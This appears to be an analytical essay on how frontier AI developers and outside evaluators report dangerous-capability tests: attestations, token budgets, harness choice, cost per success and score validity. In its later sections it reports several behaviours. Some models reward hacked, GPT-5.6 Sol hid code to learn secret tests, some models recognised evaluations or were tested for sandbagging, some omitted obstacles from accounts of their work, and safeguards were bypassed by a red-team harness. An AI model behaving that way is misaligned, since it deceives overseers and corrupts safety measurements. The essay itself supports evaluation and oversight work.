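To detect leaks, ISED recommends a secret set of questions like the one SecureBio keeps. How large it should be is an open question. Suppose a test has 200 published questions and 50 secret ones, and a model scores 80% on the published part and 70% on the secret part. The standard error of the difference is

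√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance. With 200 secret questions, the standard error would fall to about 4 points, and the same gap would be decent evidence of a leak. ISED favours withholding a large share for another reason, which is that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

### Redact, share and attest

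The tiers and the Canadian advice both let trusted people see more than the public does, but neither gives the public a way of knowing whether those people found anything wrong. STREAM's remedy tries to do this. It has four steps:

1. The developer leaves a sensitive detail out of its model report.
2. It gives that detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute.
3. It confirms in the report that it has shared this specific information.
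4. The independent party writes an attestation about the information, and the developer includes it in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues flag where they expect developers to need the remedy, such as elicitation, but allow it wherever a developer reasonably believes publication would be against the public interest.

They don't specify what an attestation must contain, and this matters a great deal. Suppose a developer keeps a 60-question test private and reports that its model got 43 questions right. An outside reviewer might write:

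> On 4 and 5 May we read all 60 questions, the full prompts and the logs of the reported run. The score of 43 is correct. The report states that the model had five attempts at each question, but the logs contain five attempts at 48 questions and one at the other 12. We saw no other runs. The developer chose us. It could remove confidential details from this statement but not our findings, and it removed nothing.

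Or the reviewer might write:

> We have examined the developer's confidential materials in depth and are satisfied that its testing was rigorous and in line with best practice.

If the first statement were wrong, anyone with the same files could show it. The public can't see the logs, but a second reviewer, a regulator or a court might. No one could clearly disprove the second statement from the files, because "rigorous" and "in depth" have no fixed meaning.

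Readers can also do something with the first statement. Assume that a question counts as correct if any attempt succeeds, and that the model has a 30% chance on each attempt. With five attempts, it gets a question right with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

It would then have got about 10 of the 12 neglected questions right instead of 3 or 4, raising its total from 43 to about 50. The sentence about other runs is also useful, because readers can see from it that the developer may have reported its lowest score.

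STREAM's own sample text is closer to the second statement. The fictional developer reports that six government experts reviewed its methods "in detail" and confirmed that its tests capture the abilities most relevant to the threat. Readers don't learn which documents the experts saw, and they have only the developer's account of what the experts concluded. The standard would be stronger if it required developers to include the reviewer's own text and a list of what the reviewer examined.

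### What reviewers have seen

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest real equivalent. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal team all the redacted text and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

METR did the same job for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in early 2026. It considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's disagreements. It accepted all five redactions, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. It found the four intellectual property labels appropriate, but noted that one of those passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It wanted to change only the public safety label, because that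 redaction also protected the company's operational security. Someone else with the full report could check these findings.

The redactions mattered less than what Anthropic had left out of the report entirely. METR asked more than two dozen questions and learned from the answers that experiments on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. It also learned that an automated search for bad incentives in the training tasks had failed on 4% of them, although Anthropic's staff had then done a basic check of those by hand. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published each of these facts. A reviewer allowed only to read the redacted passages would have missed both problems, so the right to ask questions is at least as valuable as access to the unredacted text.

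METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the best evidence that the remedy can work. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and reported that none of them believed the model had met the threshold. In private correspondence, METR learned that one employee had never directly answered the question, which readers of the public report could not have discovered. METR called the published statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

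The timing of METR's review of the sabotage report is a weakness. METR began the review on 11 February 2026 and submitted it for Anthropic's approval on 4 March, when Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks. METR based its confidence in its conclusion partly on the absence of a major incident during those weeks. A reviewer who has to vouch for a model before release won't have that evidence.

### Who chooses the reviewer, and may it disagree?

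The developer normally chooses who reviews its report and what they review. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The report's contents page lists an appendix that Anthropic redacted completely. METR noted that Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions in the report.

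An evaluator can sometimes test a model without the developer's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, three of which involved no company, all of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. But an evaluator working this way can only run its own tests, and can't vouch for anything the developer has kept private.

METR was able to say publicly that Anthropic's evidence on automated research did not adequately support the conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. When Anthropic revised its sabotage report in response to criticism, METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use its review of the original. Without that review, the corrections would have hidden what METR had found.

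Anthropic could have vetoed any of these reviews but didn't. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers might have noticed if one had never appeared. This safeguard is useful but weak, because readers would not have known why the review was missing.

METR obtained better terms for its 2026 study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a "redaction summary statement" that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This is more specific than a general endorsement, but it relies on METR's judgement of what was important. METR admits that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. It also says that each company could have left the study silently before approving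 the use of its information, and that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. METR is unusually candid about these limits, and readers of other evaluators' reports should probably assume similar pressures even where those reports don't mention them.

### What readers can rely on

Two evaluators published statements on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 or soon after. METR (2026) said its access included the final model, a helpful-only version and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's statement. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust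 formal oversight".

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes biology tests that SecureBio ran with OpenAI's content filters off. SecureBio relied on OpenAI's word that it was testing the likely launch version. It also published its finding, from after the limited release, that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology questions, while the best models refuse over 90%. In its earlier report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio gave its dates of access, 2 to 9 April, and warned that it hadn't systematically tested whether users could get round the safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on biology tests by SecureBio and by the US government's testing centre.

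These statements are useful, but they report what outsiders found with their own tests, whereas a STREAM attestation vouches for what a developer withheld about its tests. METR's reviews of Anthropic are closer to such an attestation, but they cover sabotage and automated research, not ChemBio.

Even a perfect attestation can't cover what the developer has overlooked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, so a reviewer who read every redacted word might still have missed the problem. Anthropic has since raised its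 assessment of the risk as it stood in February from "very low" to "low".

The August report also left out one incident. Anthropic had asked a Claude model with access to internal documents to review the draft, and published its criticisms. One was that this incident was among the most informative about the model's alignment, and that Anthropic could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, but a company's own AI model is hardly independent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of these reports but had not done so. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) recommends that it request one next time. An outside reviewer could read about the omitted incident and tell the public whether a shorter account would have been safe to publish.

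## Whether results need one fixed test setup or the strongest one

An outside reviewer can confirm that a developer described its test setup accurately, but whether the setup was suitable depends on what the developer wanted to find out. A developer comparing how well two models break into networks should give both the same tools, instructions and computing budget. If it wants to know how much damage one model could do, it should choose the ones that suit that model best, because a determined attacker would do the same.

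When each model has its own setup, readers can't tell how much of a gap in scores comes from the models and how much from the tuning, but a single fixed setup leaves them unable to tell how much ability the test missed. Developers still have to choose between the two even if they report their methods more fully. If every developer had explained its answer format in the 2025 virology results, readers would have known why the scores weren't comparable, but the explanations wouldn't have made them comparable.

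### How much the setup changes the score

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on running and testing models, includes an extreme case of one model tested twice on the same mathematics benchmark, with identical prompts and scoring. The model scored 0.08% when its responses were limited to eight tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and 93.18% when they were limited to 1,024. The lower limit cut off almost every response before it reached an answer.

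The 0.08% score clearly doesn't reflect the model's real ability, but launch announcements contain less obvious cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page lists a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles that measures how efficiently a model learns new skills. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that result relied on a proprietary harness that rival developers can't use, and Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness.

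Token budgets also affect results, especially on long tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can get through simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget in one such evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI doesn't specify whether 59% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points, and doesn't report the starting score, which would have made this clear. On The Last Ones, an AISI range with 32 steps, a model that completed 10 steps on the smaller budget would complete about 16 after a relative gain of 59%, but about 29 after a gain of 59 points.

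McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran a broader experiment at AISI. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple harness and much larger budgets than usual, and ran each task ten times per model. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer it submitted was right. The newest of the six came out in March 2026, so all of them are now out of date, but the differences between benchmarks are still informative:

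| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
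| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a great deal between models. On HealthBench, using more than 600 times as many tokens barely improved results, so a small token budget isn't always a handicap.

The scoring was generous, since on most of the benchmarks a run counted as a success if any of up to 999 submitted answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but much less realistic for a novice with a laboratory protocol, who may have no way of recognising the right answer.

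The same benchmark can also appear to gain a lot or a little from more compute, depending on the starting token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table shows small gains because it measures from the top of the range used in published TerminalBench tests, which runs from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens.

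### What a fixed budget can and can't compare

UK AISI has deliberately used a low token budget for some of its tests. It measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of work for a human expert) that a model can complete with a given reliability. For its set of short cyber tasks, it capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens and used a simple harness. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, but without it the models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

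A fixed token cap is a sensible way to keep a chart of progress going, but a poor basis for advising a government on what attackers could do. The best models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours at 80% reliability with 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a person needs, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

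A low token cap can also make newer models look less far ahead than they are, even when every model gets the same budget, because newer models generally make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend line for time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If time horizons doubled every 4.7 months on the smaller budget, which was AISI's earlier estimate for a somewhat longer period, a trend 60% steeper would mean doubling about every 2.9 months.

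Many models let users choose how much effort to spend on reasoning, but the same setting doesn't guarantee the same budget, either. In *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether models can spot flaws in research proposals, GPT and Gemini models set to "low" effort wrote roughly ten times as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.7 did at "low". Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the effort setting.

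McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a wide range of budgets, with the same range for each model. This removes much of the conflict, because readers can compare models at any one budget and look at the highest if they are worried about well-funded attackers. If a model's score is still rising at the highest budget, that score is only a lower limit on its ability.

The obvious drawback is the amount of compute required. On SWE-Bench Pro, 100 tasks with five runs each at up to 30 million tokens comes to as many as 15 billion tokens for one model, with or without feedback, and the runs beyond the usual budget added 0.3 points. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, and to identify the smallest budget that is still informative. Testers who plot a curve of this kind also still have to choose a harness, because they can't arrange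 harnesses along a scale as they can budgets.

### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that evaluators begin by stating what kind of claim they are testing, and then choose the setup to match:

| Claim | Setup | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, any elicitation advice followed, effort, tokens, cost and time, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
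| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of standard ones chosen beforehand | The shared setup, efficiency or cost, and known limitations |
| A model's safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary | The behaviour and safeguard settings tested, the elicitation strategy, the harness, and the budget or effort |

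Both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this scheme. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with a harness made for it, and the 62.7% can be compared with other models' results on the standard harness. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard harness would be a mistake.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves important context during a long task. A test without compaction would therefore have underestimated the model's capability. A weak setup can also distort tests of safeguards. AISI's experts built a custom harness to attack GPT-5.5's safeguards and obtained prohibited cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A test with simple prompts could have made the safeguards look stronger than they were. OpenAI also warns of the opposite error, since testers who give an imaginary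 attacker far too large a budget will exaggerate the danger.

OpenAI cites METR's time-horizon measurements as a good example of how to compare models. METR keeps its tasks and scoring fixed, but the harness can vary. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff try each new model on a small set of development tasks and then choose a suitable harness, which may be METR's own or a developer's product such as Claude Code or Codex. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. This is a compromise between using one fixed setup and using the strongest one, and probably a good one. Readers need to know about it because part of the difference between two models' time horizons may come from their harnesses.

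The phrase "strongest credible" is the weak point of OpenAI's scheme. A developer that wants a low score on a weapons test could make a modest effort and call it credible. OpenAI wants evaluators to justify their choice, which critics could then dispute, but the playbook has no minimum budget or number of attempts. It also allows evaluators to leave out details of their elicitation for security or confidentiality.

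### The government guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) takes a similar position in its *Best Practice*, published in July 2026. It distinguishes how a model produces its answers from how testers mark them. Testers should always use the same marking criteria and graders for every model, so that marking is comparable. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's ability.

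OpenAI's document mainly covers agents and attacks on safeguards. The network left both out of its own, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. The network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network is more specific about elicitation than OpenAI. It says evaluators who adjust prompts and settings should do so on different questions from the ones they use for the final score. It calls using the same questions for both one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests trying things out on two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the questions and keeping 20–30% for the final score.

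For a small test this advice is expensive. If an evaluator of a 48-question test keeps a quarter of the questions for the final score, only 12 remain. A score of 55% on 12 questions has a standard error of

√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.14,

so the 95% confidence interval covers about 28 points on each side. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set is usually what matters. With a small private test on weapons, evaluators might do better to tune on similar public questions and save all the private ones for scoring.

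The network built on a draft from NIST, the American standards institute. NIST announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Its voluntary practices cover both language models and agents, and include a section on analysing and reporting results.

NIST appears to care a good deal about fair comparison, judging by one example from the draft. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), an article from a French-language security site, describes a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens on an agent's input and output, so that no system can win just by using more tokens. Weighted tokens aren't directly comparable with AISI's totals, but the limit seems very low beside the 2.5 million that AISI already considers restrictive. It may be adequate for an agency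 choosing between two office assistants, but it would provide almost no support for a claim that a model can't carry out a cyberattack.

NIST is now extending its guidance beyond benchmarks. On 24 November 2026, it requested comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps people do things. "SI" is the US government's current term for AI.

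### Using a developer's own tool as the common harness

OpenAI wants evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. It also suggests the open-source version, Codex CLI, as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies.

One objection is that a developer that supplies the harness helps shape its own result. OpenAI develops Codex alongside its models, and updated it when launching Astra, so its models may suit Codex better than other companies' models do. The update also means Codex isn't one fixed setup, so a report would have to give the version.

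OpenAI has good reasons to use Codex for capability tests. Many people will use its models through Codex, so a test with a stripped-down interface would understate what those people can do. Codex is also meant as a minimum, so evaluators are free to try a stronger setup. In a test for dangerous abilities, a harness that suits the model raises the score, which is not in the interest of a company that wants to release the model. The remaining risk is that evaluators who are short of time will treat the minimum as enough.

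The answer is less convincing for comparisons between companies, where a high score is good publicity. Anyone can inspect open-source code, but they can't tell from it how well each company's models have learned to work with it. Suppose model A scores 80% in its developer's harness and 65% in a rival's, while the rival's model B scores 70% and 75% in the same two harnesses. Model A leads by ten points in its developer's harness and trails by ten in the rival's. An evaluator who used only one harness would report a clear winner. Running both models in both harnesses takes twice as many runs, but it shows readers that the ranking depends on the harness.

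Evaluators can also take a developer's advice without giving up their own methods. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR compared how often Sol and other public models cheated, it used results from its own ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons and then acts.

### Success rate and cost per success

OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting expected cost per success as well as success rate. Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs $20. If the attempts are independent, an attacker will need 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 of them on average, at an expected cost of

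$20 ÷ 0.05 = $400.

A 5% success rate is not reassuring if each attempt costs little. At $20 per attempt, the expected cost per success is $400, which almost anyone could afford and which is a small fraction of the roughly $15,000 available to the fictional group in STREAM's sample threat model. At $2,000 per attempt, the expected cost would be $40,000, more than that group could pay.

Cost per success isn't enough by itself, either. A second model that succeeds half the time at $200 an attempt also costs $400 per success. The two models are about equally useful to an attacker who can practise in private, but if the first failure will alert the victim, the second model is ten times as likely to work.

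An average cost also doesn't show how much the actual cost can vary. An attacker who spends $400 on the first model has a 36% chance of getting no successes, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. To be 95% sure of at least one success, the attacker would have to budget for 59 attempts, or $1,180.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which often isn't true across a whole benchmark. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model scores 5% because it always solves the same 5 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 95, paying for more attempts won't raise its score. Evaluators should therefore work out the cost for each task before averaging.

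They should also include the cost of recognising a success. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, but if someone has to pay an expert $100 to check each answer, the expected cost in the example rises from $400 to $2,400.

### Checking that the score is real

A more generous setup gives a model more chances both to solve a task and to reward hack, which means getting credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work. METR first calculated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's playbook, human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacks, and without them the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

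OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 several times over, and the problem grew worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on its ReAct harness. In some tasks, for example, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR published three estimates of its time horizon:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
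|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. For example, a model might attempt ten long tasks, solve three honestly, fail three and cheat on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if testers drop the four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these rates is clearly right, because nobody knows whether the model could have solved the four tasks honestly.

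METR didn't consider any of its three estimates robust, and its tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours in any case. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models in software and research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer.

Longer tasks may help for a while. In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people much longer, along with more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure.

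Cheating is only one of the problems a report should address. OpenAI lists the first five below, and the last three come from the practices of METR and the network:

| Problem | Usual effect on the score | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Too high | How testers looked for it, how many attempts it affected, and how the score changes with its treatment |
| Contamination | Too high | Whether the tasks were private, whether the model could look up answers, and any signs that it already knew them |
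| Refusals | Too low | How many attempts they affected |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | Too low | Tests for it, and any signs that the model recognised the evaluation |
| Broken tasks | Usually too low | How many there were, and whether testers repaired or removed them |
| Too small a budget | Too low | How many attempts ran out of tokens or time |
| A faulty copy of the model | Usually too low | Who ran the model, with what settings, and whether its scores roughly match published ones |
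| An unreliable AI marker | Either | How well its marks agreed with human marks on a sample |

Sandbagging is particularly hard to rule out. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by suggesting that a high score might lead the developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with 0% in a control condition. Its good behaviour is mildly reassuring, but would be more so if it hadn't suspected a test.

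This problem is worse with newer models. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Models can also recognise a test without showing it, so an evaluator who finds no such signs can report that, but not that the model was unaware of the test.

### What STREAM covers for agents

Many of STREAM's criteria would work for tests of agents with little change. Others would need additions:

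| What readers need to know | Does STREAM cover it? |
|---|---|
| Threat model, sample task and number of tasks | Yes |
| Model version and active safeguards | Yes |
| Harness and tools | Yes |
| Limits on time or computing | Only for full credit |
| Score and margin of error | Yes |
| Number of runs | Only for full credit |
| Human baseline, including time and resources | Yes |
| Results with other setups | Yes, though a developer may instead explain why it tried none |
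| Leaked answers | Only in the detailed grading table |
| Broken tasks | Partly, through checks on the answer key |
| Kind of claim the setup was meant to support | No separate criterion |
| Whether the score was still rising at the largest budget | No separate criterion |
| Expected cost per success | No |
| Reward hacking and its effect on the score | No separate criterion |
| Signs of sandbagging or of recognising the test | No separate criterion |

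Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends that reports state when a run stops and how testers combine several attempts into one score. STREAM already requires a brief description of the sampling strategy, so stating the stopping rule would add perhaps one sentence. A developer that published scores at several budgets could also get credit for reporting results under other test conditions.

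STREAM's omission of reward hacking is more serious. Reward hacking hardly arises when a model answers multiple-choice questions about viruses, which may be why this 2025 ChemBio checklist has no criterion for it. A developer evaluating an agent could describe the harness, budget, number of runs and confidence interval exactly as STREAM requires and still, because of reward hacking, publish a time horizon of 13 hours where METR's reviewers would have found 6.

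## Whether reporting improves without being required

If the missing details really were easy to add, developers should have added some of them by now. They have had their peers' examples since mid-2025 and a checklist since August 2025. Their reports from late 2026 are longer and in places much more exact, but some of the easiest details to add are still missing. In medicine and machine learning, where checklists have a longer history, reporting improved most when someone who controlled publication insisted on it.

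### What the 2026 reports contain

Anthropic's chapter on its ChemBio tests of Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, is the easiest to set beside a 2025 report. Checking a few items is much less than a full STREAM scoring, but it is enough to show where things have moved:

| Item | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error on the virology test | No | Yes |
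| Sample question | No | No |
| Elicitation | Prompts and tools in outline | Time, tokens, hardware and number of attempts for the newest tests |
| Score that would count as notable | For most tests | For every automated test |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion on biological weapons | No | No |

The clearest progress is in elicitation. In one of the newer tests, a model receives measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicts the measurements for others, and designs new sequences that should score higher. Anthropic reports that each model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, and made eight attempts. The 57 people who took the same test were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. These details let a reader judge whether the comparison was fair. For a full description of the three older tests, including virology, Anthropic refers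 readers to earlier system cards, and such a reference would earn no credit under STREAM.

The conclusion is harder to follow than the tests. Anthropic ran five sets of automated biology tests, and Mythos 5.1 passed the benchmark for notable ability (or the lower benchmark, where there were two) in four of them. The four included both sets aimed at Anthropic's higher threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic still decided the model had not crossed this threshold. Experts who worked with the model had found that it produced few new ideas, presented over-optimistic plans, and made mistakes only a specialist would catch.

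That may well be the right decision, since Anthropic treats the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence. But if a model can pass a benchmark without consequence, readers can't tell from the benchmark what would have changed the decision. The same problem came up in November with the next model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had asked teams to plan difficult biology projects with the model's help, and graders estimated reproducing the plans without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision but asked what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic could have answered this in one sentence, for example by naming a feasibility score that would have led to a different decision.

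Anthropic has been more specific about AI research. In September, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed that threshold, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, and thezvi compared the two figures to argue that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed the threshold. The argument isn't conclusive, because METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model. But Anthropic had given readers a figure to compare the estimate with, which they didn't have in biology.

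Google's reporting has changed the most in size. After its late and thin first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it published a 14-page model card and the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. The safety report gives about 12 pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with separate parts on threat models, outside testing, and whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. Google had begun to explain its threat models a year earlier in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, where it named the sources it used (public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement) and called its estimates of harm highly uncertain.

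Google's longer report is still hard to interpret, though. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* welcomes its length but complains of scores with no way to tell what they meant. It also accuses Google of switching between older Gemini models in different comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. Google's 2025 graph was also flawed, because it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. If the accusation is fair, Google now reports much more but still has a problem with how it compares new models with its older ones.

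OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 Astra contains several unflattering results. According to the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI reported that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, and that it found regressions in their resistance to attacks on their safeguards. Six days after publishing the earlier GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

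Two other organisations show how little space good reporting can take. Meta published a card for Llama 4 in 2025 that experts criticised for being as thin as Google's. In its report on a later model, Muse Spark Contemplating, Meta prints its own scores on four ChemBio tests beside those of its rivals. On the virology test its model scored 51.9%, against 49.5% for GPT-5.4 and 46.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table has no margins of error, and chance could explain gaps of this size on a test of about 320 questions. SecureBio, testing an OpenAI model before release, needed only a few sentences and a graph to report a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% over at least ten runs, the absence of refusals, and the fact that the model beat every expert who had taken the test. (That narrow margin presumably covers only the variation between runs.)

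None of this proves that developers were copying each other or following STREAM. Anthropic's ChemBio chapter doesn't mention the standard. Developers also had other reasons to report more, including new laws, sharper criticism, and models that had come much closer to dangerous thresholds.

The changes at Anthropic nevertheless fit the idea that developers copy what a peer has done and otherwise wait until someone asks, though four items from one company are very weak evidence. Anthropic has added margins of error, for which a peer had set an example in 2025. In biology, it still does not print a sample question or name the results that would have changed its conclusion, and no peer had done either. Elicitation improved even though no 2025 report had met STREAM's minimum, but the European code of practice requires elicitation to be state-of-the-art. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation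 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers with that requirement, and by November 2025 at least one was describing flexible token limits in its cyber tests and results from five attempts per question in its weapons tests.

### What surveys of published results show

Frontier developers' safety chapters are a small part of what the industry publishes about its models. Evaluation Cards, the software that collects published results automatically, covers far more. Reuel and colleagues used it to calculate four main figures:

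| Measure | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Results that lacked at least one basic setting | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Documentation | Fields filled in for the median benchmark, out of 28 | 10.7% |
| Single source | Pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Disagreement | Groups of comparable results from several organisations in which scores differed by more than 5% | 51.9% of 181 |

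A "result" in the first row is one model's score on one benchmark by one specific metric. The basic settings are the temperature and maximum answer length and, for tests of agents, also the harness, plan and limits. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% of results and the temperature from 93.9%. The plan and limits were missing from every agent result.

These settings matter because a tight length limit can reduce a good score to almost zero. But the 96.5% probably overstates how much developers conceal. Reuel and colleagues gather results from leaderboards, public repositories and testing software, and they acknowledge that a field may be empty because nobody captured the information. A developer may have given its token limit in a PDF that the software never read. Some reasoning models also don't let users set a temperature, so there would be none to report.

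The comparison between developers and outside evaluators needs the same caution. The collection has results from both for 180 model-benchmark pairs, where outside evaluators filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and developers 0.0%. Developers may well report less, but a figure of exactly zero suggests that the software may have no working way of collecting their settings. If so, the figure is weak evidence of how open they are.

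The figure for single sources is more reliable because published scores are easier to collect than settings. Only about 900 of the 49,865 pairs had results from more than one party. For nearly all the rest, readers have no second measurement to check the score against.

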